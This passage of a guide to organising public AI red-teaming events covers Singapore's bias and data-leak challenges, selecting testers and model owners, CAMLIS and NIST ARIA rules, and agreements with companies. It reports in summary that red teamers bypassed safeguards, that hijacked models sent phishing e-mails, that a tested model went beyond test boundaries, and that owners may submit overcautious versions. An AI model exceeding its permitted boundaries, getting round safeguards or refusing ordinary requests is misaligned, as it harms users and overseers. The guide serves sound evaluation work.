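For Singapore's first challenge, IMDA asked a partner institute in each of nine countries to help identify experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The countries were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Participants did not have to qualify by score. Fifty-four people attended the in-person event in November 2024, 45 of them as testers.

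Unlike entrants in an open qualifier with fixed scenarios, the experts helped decide what they would test. In two online workshops in October, before the event, IMDA asked each expert for at least ten examples of bias in English and their own language, covering nine categories such as gender, religion and disability. The experts then voted on the categories of greatest concern in their countries. Some of their answers did not fit these categories, which drew on a benchmark for English speakers in the United States. The Indian experts added caste and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese explained that age bias in their country often works against the young, because people regard their elders as wiser. The organisers turned the answers into five groups of tasks, one of them for biases unique to a country.

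On the day, each delegation tested three of four models from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. They had two hours to test in English and two more to compare English with their own language. IMDA told them to behave like ordinary users, not attackers, because it wanted to know how stereotypes appear in everyday use. The testers flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and the annotators accepted 1,335 of them, about 30 per tester. Gender was the largest category, at 26.1% of the accepted findings.

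Annotators accepted 49.2% of the flagged responses in English and 67.2% of those in the regional languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that protection against cultural bias is weaker outside English, but treats the results as indicative only, partly because testers' command of each language influenced them. Caution is also warranted because different people judged the two sets, and because the percentages measure how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often a model shows bias. At the closing session, the delegations from India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore said that harmful answers were easier to get in English, while the others said they were easier to get in their own languages.

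IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the accepted findings took a single prompt. This shows that long conversations were unnecessary, but the scoring encouraged single-prompt findings. A finding earned three points if it took one prompt, one point if it took three, and none if it took more.

A second phase took place online from 9 to 20 December, with 308 participants from seven of the countries, who could log in whenever they liked. They flagged 3,104 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,887. That is about six accepted findings per person in twelve days, compared with 30 per tester in half a day at the in-person event. The difference can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the in-person experts had travelled to Singapore for the event, had a day of training and sat next to their teammates. The online phase produced more findings in total and added Tamil to the languages.

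In January 2026 IMDA held a second challenge with 14 countries, this time on the leakage of confidential data from AI applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, says that entry was by invitation and that each partner institute nominated five people proficient in English and a regional language. It puts the total at over 80, although five from each of 14 institutes would make 70. The group was more technical than the first, with AI developers and cybersecurity specialists alongside linguists and sociologists. In three hours they attempted seven challenges in English and the same seven in their own language. Everyone solved at least one in each language, but only six people solved them all.

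IMDA sorted the attempts into four broad types. Three of them succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English. For example, attempts that rely on how a system breaks text into small units succeeded 52.54% of the time in the regional languages and 21.59% in English. Attempts that rely on social conventions and cultural norms succeeded less often in the regional languages (26.26%) than in English (37.56%). This is unexpected, since cultural knowledge should be most useful for this type. The applications may have learned too little about local customs for these attempts to work, or a more technical group of testers may have been less practised in this approach, but the published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

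Another observation from 2026 supports recruiting by language. The Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within 30 minutes, then tried Vietnamese prompts on applications set up for other regional languages, such as Malay, but did not get comparable results. An organiser therefore cannot assume that a team that is strong in one Asian language will find the weaknesses in another.

### Choosing by score or reserving seats

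Suppose 450 people enter a qualifier for 30 seats in a competition. Of these, 300 work in security, 100 in AI and 50 in law and policy. The qualifier rewards skill with prompts, so 8% of the security group reach the top 30, compared with 5% of the AI group and 2% of the law and policy group. The alternative in the table reserves a fixed number of seats for each group and gives them to the best scorers in that group.

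| Group | Entrants | Seats by score | Share of group admitted | Reserved seats | Share of group admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 300 | 24 | 8% | 12 | 4% |
| AI | 100 | 5 | 5% | 8 | 8% |
| Law and policy | 50 | 1 | 2% | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 450 | 30 | 6.7% | 30 | 6.7% |

Selection by score gives 80% of the seats to security people, who make up two-thirds of the entrants. Law and policy people make up one in nine entrants but only one of the thirty finalists. Scores are only part of the reason, because so few law and policy people entered that they would have had only about three seats even if every group had qualified at the same rate. An organiser that wants more of them in the final should therefore examine its recruitment before faulting the test.

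If the organiser selects finalists by score, everyone can understand the result and nobody can accuse the organiser of favouritism. The 30 finalists will probably also find the most failures. However, many of those failures may be similar. There is also only one lawyer among them, so she can't check doubtful points with a colleague, and the event has no legal expertise if she falls ill.

With reserved seats, ten people from law and policy can divide up the questions and disagree with one another. But 12 security people lose their places to entrants with lower scores, and some of them will object. The organiser has to defend its numbers, since no formula determines whether law and policy should get ten seats or six. It also has to decide how to classify a former programmer who now practises law, and some entrants will claim to belong to whichever group has the most seats left. If a group is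 small, its reserved seats may go to people who cannot make a model fail. Requiring a minimum score from everyone guards against this.

The better method depends on the purpose of the event. When the aim is to find technical weaknesses in a fixed list, it is hard to do better than selecting by score. For testing a risk taxonomy, or for examining bias and legal harm, I expect reserved seats to be worth the loss of prompting skill, because people who can recognise those failures are scarce.

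Organisers can combine selection by score with selection for balance, for instance by filling half the seats by score and using the other half to correct the balance. They can also change the qualifier so that entrants have to explain what is wrong with ten answers, as well as produce failures of their own. This would give lawyers and doctors a fairer chance to show what they know. Organisers would have to find people to mark the explanations, which is harder than counting successful attacks.

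### Preparing participants

Organisers that require less expertise from participants have to train them more. IMDA did not expect cultural experts to know how to evaluate a language model, and it considers clear guidance and ample time on the platform critical to the success of its 2024 event. The day before the contest, participants had a 90-minute introduction to red teaming, an hour on writing prompts and an hour on how annotators would judge the results. Annotators had a separate half-day exercise that included borderline cases.

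The 2026 challenge required more technical preparation. Participants learned how AI applications work internally and practised on a sample application with rising levels of difficulty. The organisers barred them from overloading the applications, sharing answers or working together, and limited their use of other AI tools.

A drawback of training is that people tend to use what they have just learned. If an instructor demonstrates two approaches in the morning, a large part of the afternoon's findings will be variations on them. In 2024, IMDA tried to counter this by giving each team ten bonus points for every ten unique findings. A simpler precaution is to teach everyone the rules, the platform and the definition of a valid finding, but show only a few examples of failures, taken from a system that is not in the event.

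### Pay, prizes and travel

Public events rely heavily on unpaid labour. If every participant at DEF CON 31 had one full session, they gave about 1,870 hours to the companies and the organisers. The three graphics processors awarded were worth about $7 for each of those hours, but they went to three people, and the rest worked for the experience.

A larger prize fund does not necessarily change this. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in its 2025 competition, or just under ten cents per attempt. Such prizes attract skilled people who expect to win and are willing to spend many evenings competing, but they offer little incentive to a nurse whose knowledge the organiser needs for one afternoon. Singapore's 2026 challenge had only token prizes, for the three best scorers in English and the best from each country in its regional language, but participants had the standing of invited experts, and their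 employers may have counted the trip as work.

Paying for time as well as results would solve part of the problem. An academic who had tested models for several companies under contract told Singh and colleagues that the arrangement mostly benefited both sides and that she learned from every model. But she did not depend on the income, and she acknowledged that such work looks different to people who live on it, because it is temporary and comes without employment benefits. Another interviewee, a design researcher and artist, observed that civil society groups, especially those working on online violence against women, often end up being asked to test these systems. Organisers who want these groups' knowledge should budget a fee for it from the start. A flat fee with a small prize on top would be fairer than a large prize alone, and would give participants less reason to submit doubtful findings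 in bulk.

Travel keeps people away even when entry is free. Participants who won a place through the ARIA qualifier from home still had to get to Arlington, Virginia, for a three-day event. For DEF CON 31, SeedAI flew in the 220 community college students from 18 states, most of whom would presumably not have gone to Las Vegas on their own. This widened access more than any change to the entry rules could have, but it is expensive and requires someone to select the students.

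Students saw the event differently. One from Long Beach City College came especially for the AI contest and liked that anyone could take part, since it required language rather than code. Another, whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, suspected the companies of only wanting data. Both were competing on the same terms as professional hackers. A public scoreboard can excite a student near the top, as it did the cybersecurity student from Dakota, but a beginner who is losing may take it as confirmation that the field is for other people. Organisers could avoid this by letting newcomers choose whether to appear on the scoreboard, or by giving them a separate one.

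Online events remove the cost of travel, but they still take time. After the 2024 event in Singapore, many testers agreed that future workshops should invite students and volunteers from many disciplines, who would have more time to write careful prompts and analyse the conversations afterwards. This is sensible, but it would also make the event more dependent on people who can afford to work unpaid.

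### Why a varied group is not a representative sample

An organiser who recruits security specialists, lawyers, students and speakers of nine languages still cannot say that "the public" has tested the system, because a varied group is not necessarily a representative sample. In a representative sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can use the sample to draw conclusions about the whole population. Nobody knows what chance a given American had of taking part in the ARIA qualifier. People had to hear about it, be interested in AI and find the time, and finalists also had to score well. Each of these steps favoured some people over others in ways that nobody measured.

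Recruiting more kinds of people does not make a small team representative. Including a lawyer adds variety, but her opinions do not represent those of the legal profession. IMDA acknowledges that its small groups of experts may not fully represent the diversity of culture and language within each country. India's delegation tested only in English and Hindi at both in-person events. IMDA's list of India's three main concerns, which are caste, religion and gender, comes from the votes of a handful of experts, and a survey of Indians might produce a different list.

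It is still worth recruiting a varied group of testers, because between them they will recognise more kinds of failure. Their variety does not, however, let the organiser estimate how many users would encounter a failure or take offence. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) describes a wider choice of testers as critical, but as only one part of holding companies to account.

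An organiser can still find out much about who was missing. One artist gave Singh and colleagues the basic method, which is to look around the room and ask who is missing. This works better if the organiser lists, before recruitment starts, who uses the target and who else its answers affect. For an office assistant, the list would include part-time staff, people who use a screen reader, employees working in a second language and job applicants whose letters the assistant summarises. The organiser can then compare the list with the people who applied, those who took part, those who submitted at least one finding and those who reached the final. If a group is absent from the applications, the call did not reach it. If a group applies but disappears in the qualifier, that suggests a problem with the test. People who sign up but never log in may have had trouble with the software or the hours,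 and sending them a short message to ask why takes little effort.

Participants should be free to leave such questions unanswered, and the organiser should store the answers separately from the submissions. Otherwise, the people the organiser most wants to hear from may have the best reasons to stay away.

The organiser can also use the findings to check how much the event relied on one group, by removing that group's submissions and seeing which failures disappear from the list. If removing the four lawyers' submissions removes every legal error, the event relied on four people for that whole category, and participants probably missed other legal errors. Tasks that few people attempted deserve the same attention. At DEF CON 31, the least popular task, which concerned inconsistent treatment of majority and minority groups, drew only 191 conversations.

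A small second round can then fill the most important gaps. Singapore's 2026 challenge added five countries, including Cambodia, which made the comparison between English and Khmer possible. The 2024 event had tested for bias, not leaks, but it had no Khmer speakers, so it could not have found any failure in that language.

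## Setting criteria for model owners and their systems

An event needs entry rules for systems as well as for people, because participants can only find failures the systems are capable of. A chatbot without file access, for example, cannot leak a salary file. If no system at the event has file access, the report will contain no leaked files, and a hurried reader may conclude that office AI protects confidential files well.

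The number of systems admitted also determines how much testing each one gets. If thirty people test for six hours on each of two days, they provide 360 hours of testing. Divided evenly across six categories of risk, that allows 15 hours per category for each of four systems, but only six hours if there are ten systems. An organiser who admits every applicant may not learn enough about any of the systems.

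Letting one owner enter a specially protected version of its system is also unfair to competitors that submit the product they actually sell. An organiser that publishes its criteria before applications open can cite them when it refuses a system, even a sponsor's.

### Four systems at CAMLIS

The October 2024 exercise at the CAMLIS conference is the best-known case in which model owners had to apply. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it aimed to assess the weaknesses of each model and the security of its provider, and to find out whether NIST's AI 600-1 works as a framework for evaluating generative AI.

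Humane Intelligence invited owners to offer their systems that summer. Axios reported that the product had to be one people use for workplace productivity, such as coding or automating a process, and that the owner had to be willing to have it tested for a variety of issues. Kennedy and colleagues add that the organisers judged each application against "specific criteria", but do not list them. A search did not find the original call, so it is unclear what else the organisers asked for, how many owners applied and whether any were refused.

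The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, names four owners that took part. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, Anote's platform for AI modelling, Synthesia's software for generating video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. Together, these systems covered ordinary chat, video, and question answering over documents, in which the software searches a set of files and passes the relevant passages to the model.

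The red teamers, who had won their places in the online qualifier, worked in two teams. They used an interface built for testing to try to make each target produce violative outcomes in six risk categories. They also had to assess how useful the taxonomy was for each target and category. Company representatives were present, and the finalist who wrote *Red Teaming 2* talked to engineers from Meta, Microsoft and other developers, as well as officials from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House science office.

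According to The Decoder, participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups in some languages other than English, and other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. Participants reportedly also found that some AI 600-1 categories were defined too vaguely to use in practice.

The figure of 139 is hard to interpret. Four targets and six categories make 24 combinations, an average of just under six findings each, but neither account gives a breakdown, and most of the findings could come from one weak product. The full report was never published, so nobody outside can check how many of the 139 were really new. The number of attempts is also missing, so the figure can't be converted into a failure rate.

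The targets were too different to rank. A failure of Synthesia's generator might be a video in which a lifelike presenter says something harmful. Robust Intelligence sold protection for other companies' AI, so a failure there presumably means its product let through something it should have stopped. Llama is a model that other companies build into their products, not office software in itself. Kennedy and colleagues write that each scenario targeted office software, while The Decoder names only the model. If the testers used Llama inside an office application, some failures may be due to the application's filters rather than Meta's model. If they used it alone, the organisers applied the workplace condition loosely.

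For other organisers, the verdict on AI 600-1 is probably the most useful result, but the exercise used six categories and so tested at most half of the profile's twelve risks. The choice of targets may also have contributed to the complaints. One of the risks was unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI, which are hard to imagine with a document search tool. A tester who finds no failures may blame the definition when the target is unsuitable. An organiser who wants to test a taxonomy should therefore draw up a grid of targets and categories before admitting anyone, and mark where each failure could plausibly occur. If a category has no marks, the organiser should find another target for it or drop it.

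### NIST's rules for ARIA applications

NIST took a different approach to admission for its ARIA pilot, which ran in the same months. NIST (2024) explains that, as a neutral party, it does not select systems, and it tests only technology that the owner has submitted. Anyone who could submit a system and comply with the rules could take part.

The rules are in Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, and most of them are technical:

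- The application had to hold a conversation in text and accept prompts of at least 512 characters, roughly 85 words. NIST admits that this threshold is arbitrary. It was meant to keep the tests close to ordinary use.
- The application could adapt to a user within a session but had to return to the same initial state afterwards. Otherwise one tester's conversation could change what the next tester saw.
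- Software had to generate all the answers, with no human help from the owner's side.
- The application had to work with NIST's own interface, which recorded every exchange.
- Owners had to plan for up to 2,000 exchanges in each scenario.

Owners could choose which of the three scenarios (television spoilers, meal planning and travel) to enter, but from June 2024 every application had to go through model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* limited each team to one application per scenario.

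Each team also had to submit a system description covering the underlying language model and any changes to it, the safeguards, the data, the tests run during development and the computers that would process the prompts. NIST asked teams to summarise their experience of building the application and to recommend improvements to the programme.

The main difference from CAMLIS is that owners built or adapted their applications to fit the test, using scenarios and definitions of permitted and prohibited output that NIST had published in advance. This makes the conditions more uniform, but the results are weaker evidence about products on the market, because a team that does well has shown that it can build, for example, a television guide that doesn't reveal endings when the team knows it will be tested on that.

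The ARIA pilot did not rank systems, even though it tested them under uniform conditions. Schwartz and colleagues state that ARIA is not a comparative test to find the most accurate model. In its pilot report, NIST gives example scores for three applications but warns that comparing them is not meaningful because each had a different task.

One part of the rules was difficult to enforce because NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement* left the applications on the owners' own servers. NIST's interface could request an application's version, but the owner's team decided what the reply contained. An owner could therefore have changed the underlying model halfway through, and NIST might not have noticed.

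The timetable may partly explain why only five organisations took part. Registration opened on 15 August 2024 and testing began on 2 September. NIST had published a first version of the plan in May, but an owner who first heard of the pilot when registration opened had 18 days to sign an agreement, adapt an application and write the documentation.

### Criteria an organiser can use

An organiser of a smaller event can combine the two approaches by accepting real products, as CAMLIS did, and checking them against written technical rules like NIST's. Eight criteria cover most of what can go wrong.

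Relevance is the first criterion, because an unsuitable product wastes time even if its owner behaves well. The product should be of the announced type, and several of the event's risk categories should apply to it. For example, office software that reads documents aloud may not suit an event on leaks of confidential data.

The owner also has to provide a fixed version of the system, or judges will not be able to reproduce the findings. The model, its standing instructions, the filters around it and the settings all have to stay the same, since a change to any of them can make a failure disappear. Company engineers who watch a tester break the product will want to fix it immediately, and should do so on a separate copy.

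The target should have the same safeguards as the product customers use or, if the product is not yet on sale, the safeguards the owner plans to release. If the target's safeguards are weaker, the owner can dismiss the findings, and if they are stronger, the event will make the product look safer than it is. At DEF CON 31, the suppliers' safeguards differed too much for a fair comparison.

Organisers easily underestimate how much capacity they need. Thirty people who each send one message a minute would use up ARIA's 2,000 exchanges in 67 minutes. Many services also suspend accounts that send unusual numbers of messages or repeatedly trigger a filter, and red teamers do both. The owner therefore has to exempt the event's accounts from suspension while leaving the filters on.

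Testers and judges need documentation of what the product is for and what it must not do, because otherwise they cannot distinguish a failure from intended behaviour. A detailed description of the safeguards, however, gives testers knowledge that most attackers lack. The organiser can reserve that description for the judges, or give it to testers only if the event is meant to simulate an attack by an insider.

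The target must not contain live customer data. If it does, a successful tester commits a real breach against customers who never agreed to take part. The owner can fill the product with invented personnel files and contracts instead. If the product can send e-mails or change records, the owner should connect it only to test accounts. NIST went further in ARIA and ruled out any personal information, so its red teamers tried to extract plot endings instead.

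Someone at the company has to be available to respond when the target stops working or a tester finds an urgent problem. NIST's agreement has a space to name a principal investigator on the owner's side. The contact can explain how the product is supposed to behave, but should have no vote on whether a submission is valid.

Finally, the owner has to consent to the full scope of testing. If owners can remove categories, they will tend to remove the ones that worry them most, and those categories will be missing from the report. The CAMLIS organisers addressed this in their call by asking for owners willing to be tested for a variety of issues. Listing the categories is safer because people can interpret "a variety" differently.

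The table separates what the organiser should insist on from what it can only hope for.

| Criterion | Required | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The announced type of product; several of the event's risk categories can occur in it | It covers a category that no other target covers |
| Fixed version | No changes from the rehearsal until judging ends | The owner keeps the version for later retesting |
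| Same safeguards | The filters and settings that customers have | A customer account for comparison |
| Access and capacity | It passes a rehearsal with the planned number of simultaneous users | A second server in reserve |
| Documentation | Two pages on purpose, components, safeguards and prohibited behaviour | Results of earlier tests and known weaknesses |
| No live customer data | Invented data and test accounts only | Sample files as varied as those of a real office |
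| Technical contact | One named person whom the organiser can reach during testing | An engineer at the event |
| Scope | Written consent to every listed category that applies | Suggestions for risks the organiser has missed |

### Two applicants

Take two invented companies that apply to an event on workplace software with six risk categories, including breaches of privacy.

Pellow has 14 employees and sells an assistant that answers questions about a firm's documents. It offers the version its customers use, agrees to freeze it and accepts all six categories. It has loaded 300 invented contracts and personnel files. The founder will answer the phone during testing. The application has two obvious weaknesses. Pellow's servers can handle only 15 users at once, and its two-page documentation includes no earlier test results because the company has never done any tests.

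Castrane has 6,000 employees and sells software that summarises meetings. It sends 40 pages of documentation and an outside audit, offers practically unlimited capacity and promises to bring two engineers. But it wants to use its demonstration version, which has an extra filter that customers do not get. It updates the model every Tuesday and cannot make an exception. It also asks the organiser to leave out privacy, because a regulator is investigating a leak.

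The organiser should admit Pellow and refuse Castrane. Splitting the thirty testers into two shifts would solve the problem of Pellow's limited capacity, and its documentation, though short, meets the minimum. Companies that have never tested their products are also among those with the most to gain, and Kennedy and colleagues give support for small and medium-sized firms as one reason to hold such exercises.

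Castrane fails three required criteria. With the extra filter, testers would examine a product that nobody can buy. If an update arrives during the event, judges may be unable to reproduce the previous day's findings. A report on meeting software that leaves out privacy would mislead its readers, although the company's request is understandable because its lawyers do not want to create new evidence during an investigation. The organiser can give Castrane these three reasons and a date by which it may apply again.

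If the organiser had added up marks for each criterion, Castrane might well have won on documentation, capacity and staff. Required criteria should therefore be pass or fail, and organisers should use desirable criteria only to choose among applicants who have passed.

Sometimes more systems meet the criteria than an event can test. NIST faces this problem in AITE, a newer programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that owners may submit any model that complies with the programme's interface and evaluation criteria, but the first phase takes only a limited number. An event organiser in this position could first choose the combination of targets that covers the most risk categories, then draw lots for any remaining places. Choosing the most famous companies would attract more press,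 but their products may all be chatbots with similar weaknesses.

### Which owners volunteer

However good their criteria, organisers can only choose among the model owners who apply. Nobody can make a company donate a model, so the companies at an event are self-selected and may differ from the rest of the market in ways that affect the results.

Model owners who volunteer may be more careful than average, since an owner that has already tested its product has less to fear from thirty outsiders. At CAMLIS, one of the four owners was an AI security company. Another was Meta, which lets anyone download Llama, so outsiders could have tested the model without an invitation. Four companies are too few to prove a pattern, but they do not look like a random sample of firms that sell office software.

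An event that relies on volunteers could make the market look considerably safer than it is. Suppose careful companies make 20 of the 100 office assistants on the market and careless companies make the other 80. Leaks are possible in four of the careful companies' products and 60 of the careless companies', or 64% of the market. Five careful and four careless companies then volunteer one product each, and these products are typical of their kind, so leaks are possible in one of the five and three of the four. Even if the event found every leak, it would find them in only four of the nine products, or 44%.

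Volunteers may also be less careful than average. A small firm with no red team of its own has a strong reason to apply because the testing is free. NIST similarly tells companies considering ARIA that they can find out what is working, compare themselves with others under the same conditions, make changes and submit again. Because careful and less careful owners both have reasons to volunteer, the organiser cannot correct the figures by assuming that the real market is worse, or better, than the results.

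The organiser can influence who applies. NIST let ARIA's teams withhold their names, so that each could see how it compared with the others without the public knowing which company had done badly. This should attract owners who are less sure of their products, but it also prevents customers from using the results to choose between suppliers. NIST also forbade owners to claim or imply that the government had endorsed their application, which makes participation less attractive to companies that mainly want an endorsement to advertise.

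Some owners may offer a safer version than the one they sell, even without meaning to deceive. A product manager who hears that hackers are coming may turn on every available filter. ARIA had partial protection against this. According to the pilot report, NIST counted it as a violation if an application either released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a television guide that refused to discuss any plot would have failed. Other organisers can copy this by including ordinary requests among the tasks and counting unreasonable refusals. This removes the advantage of an overcautious version, though a version that is safer without being less useful would still get through.

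Organisers should record which owners they invited, which replied, applied or withdrew, and which they refused and why. Neither account of CAMLIS gives these figures. Readers should be more cautious if four companies accepted out of 50 invited than if four accepted out of six. The record also allows the report to say "four of the six companies we approached" instead of "leading office AI products", which invites conclusions about products that nobody tested.

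### Donated access, purchased access and open-weight models

An organiser worried about self-selection among model owners can also include systems whose owners did not volunteer. It can buy access as an ordinary customer or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

An owner that donates access can help in ways that are hard to replace. It can freeze the system's version, raise usage limits, supply invented data, explain odd behaviour and fix the problems participants find. But the organiser depends on the owner's goodwill, and a company may withdraw if early results are embarrassing. NIST's agreement let either side end it with 30 days' notice.

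With purchased access, the organiser chooses the target, can include companies that would never volunteer, and gets the same product as customers. However, the owner may change the product overnight without notice, and the supplier's terms may forbid this kind of testing. Accounts may be suspended on the first morning, and participants may face legal threats. Unless the owner has published a safe harbour, the organiser should take legal advice before asking volunteers to test a purchased product. The organiser also has to load its own invented data and may have no one to call when a tester finds something dangerous.

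A purchased account is most useful as a check on a donated model. Before the event, the organiser writes 100 test prompts, some harmless and some not, and runs them several times on both the donated version and the version on sale. If the donated version produces three violative outcomes per hundred prompts and the version on sale produces fifteen, the owner should explain the difference. The organiser can run the same prompts again after the event to check whether the donated version has changed.

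Repeating only the event's successful attacks on the product on sale would show whether customers are exposed to the same failures, but it would not reveal whether the donated version was safer than that product. Detecting this also requires repeating the attempts that failed at the event, because any failures the event missed would be among them.

With an open-weight model, organisers can be sure that the version stays fixed. They run their own copy, which nobody can alter from outside, and another team can repeat the test on the identical model years later. The Royal Society used Llama 2 for its workshop on scientific disinformation. Organisers also do not need the developer to agree to the test. NIST has found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading American ones to hijacking, in which an attacker gets the model to carry out harmful actions such as sending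 phishing e-mails. Few developers would volunteer for such a comparison, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

To test a downloaded model, the organiser has to provide the computers, which are expensive for a large model. A more serious drawback is that the tests don't cover the finished products built on the model. A company that builds an office assistant on Llama adds its own instructions, filters and document search, which may remove some failures and introduce others. Findings about the model alone are useful to everyone who builds on it, but they do not show whether a particular assistant would reveal a confidential salary file.

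For an event on office software, donated products are the best starting point, with each checked against a purchased account. If an important supplier declines, the organiser can add an open-weight model to fill a gap in the risk categories, as long as the report doesn't present it as a substitute for the missing product.

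## Agreeing terms with companies

An owner that offers its product for testing will usually attach conditions, and the organiser has little bargaining power because the owner can withdraw. Professional evaluators of the largest models have the same problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies, with no uniform rules. An organiser should therefore agree in writing, before recruiting anyone, which jobs the company will do at the event and what it can stop the organiser from publishing.

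### The roles a company can hold

A company can supply a target, provide the platform, fund the event, judge submissions or give technical help. Each role is acceptable alone, and a company that supplies a target has to give some technical help anyway. Problems arise when that company also takes on any of the other roles.

The worst combination of roles for a company is supplying the system under test and judging the findings. At an event for the office assistant, its maker would decide whether a leaked salary file is a valid finding or the intended behaviour. A supplier that also provides the platform has a less visible advantage, because it can watch the attacks as they arrive, adjust the target, and keep the only record of the event. The organiser can guard against this by copying every exchange to its own server during the event.

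If a company both supplies a model and funds the event, the organiser may soften the report in the hope of money for next year's event. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors in money or free use of its models, and states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. This rule is sensible, but future payments can still depend on whether the company invites the assessors back. Organisers can reduce the pressure by collecting all the money before testing starts and by finding some funders who have no product at the event.

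Refusing payment does not remove the pressure entirely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and usage credits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for objecting when a company wanted text removed.

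Business ties outside the event can also create conflicts of interest. The consultancy Accenture is a paid evaluator of Anthropic's models, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators inside a company should have no other significant business with it. A platform provider that sells AI security products can have the opposite conflict, because it benefits if the event finds many failures.

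Disclosing a company's involvement is the easiest safeguard against its influence, but also the weakest. Readers of the DEF CON 31 report can find out that two suppliers helped write it, but they can't tell how a fully independent report would have differed. Using judges with no ties to any supplier prevents such influence earlier. If an organiser can't find enough of these judges, it can let company staff comment on submissions in writing and have the judges record why they accepted or ignored each comment. No company should have a veto over the results, whatever its roles.

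### The written agreement

The table sets out eight clauses that an agreement with a model owner needs.

| Clause | The company's interest | The public's interest | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | No damage to customers or live systems | Tests of every announced risk | A list of targets and prohibited actions; participants may try anything else on those targets |
| Participants' accounts | Power to stop real abuse | No penalty for people who keep to the rules | Special accounts for the event; no action against personal accounts over conduct the rules allow |
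| Confidentiality | Protection of trade secrets and unrepaired faults | Participants who can talk about what they did | No secrets for participants; a few named judges sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Ownership and reuse of data | Material for repairs; attacks that do not spread | A full record for research, including failed attempts | Participants license their work to the organiser; the company gets a copy at once, the public a cleaned version later |
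| Naming of models | Not being the only name in the headline | Knowing which products failed | One rule for all owners, fixed before testing |
| Time to fix | Repairs before attackers read the report | A warning while it is still useful | Up to 90 days, less if the repair is ready |
| Right to publish | Correction of errors | Unfavourable findings in full | Two weeks for comments; narrow redactions; no veto |
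| Duty to reply | No admissions that a court could use | Knowing what the owner intends to do | A dated answer to each accepted finding: repaired, planned, disputed, or left as it is with reasons |

The scope clause has to cover what the target does as well as what participants do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the boundaries of the test. If the target can browse the web or send e-mails, the parties should agree which systems it can reach, who may switch it off, and who pays if it causes damage elsewhere. Participants should not be liable for what the target does after they make a permitted request.

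Protecting only event accounts is not enough, because many participants also use the company's products at work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes bans on researchers' credit cards and e-mail addresses that made it difficult to open a new account. If a company spots a participant's name in the event logs and closes her personal account, she may lose a tool she needs for her job.

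Confidentiality terms written for professional evaluators do not suit a public event. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which treat the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable for a small team that examines unreleased models, but an organiser can't impose it on 500 people with phones. It is easier to give participants nothing that has to stay secret. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. Most events could manage with two, one for participants and one for judges. The agreement should be public so that readers can see what the company controlled.

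The excerpts also let assessors use their work for non-commercial research and publication, in some cases under a licence back from OpenAI. At a public event, a company that owned the data could use it to improve its next model and keep it from everyone else. Participants should know before they enter whether the company will train on their prompts. Knowing this would have let the student at DEF CON 31 who suspected the companies of harvesting data decide whether the exchange was fair.

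Anonymity helped to bring eight developers to DEF CON 31, but it only works if an event has several similar targets. If an event has only one video generator, for example, the organisers can't hide its identity. The parties have to agree the rules on naming before the first result arrives, because afterwards the owners that did well will want publicity and the others won't. One option is to name every owner and version from the start, but link individual findings to them only after the repair period ends.

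Security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days, according to Longpre and colleagues, but some repairs are much faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI repaired them within one business day of the report, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The UK's AI Security Institute submitted more than a dozen reports to OpenAI, and the repairs included retraining a model, which takes longer. The 90 days should therefore be an upper limit. For an unusually dangerous fault, the organiser can grant one extension and publish a general description in the meantime. Without a final date, an owner could prevent publication by never finishing the repair.

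The right to publish causes the most disputes. OpenAI's excerpts require assessors to get written approval before publishing, which OpenAI says is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. The involvement of communications staff gives readers reason to wonder whether such a review went beyond confidentiality and accuracy, and they have no way to tell.

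METR has had better terms elsewhere. It sent companies a draft of its Frontier Risk Report one week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

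Organisers of public events can copy these redaction terms almost unchanged. They should also insist on publishing the evidence, since readers who see only a verdict have to trust the judges. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement.

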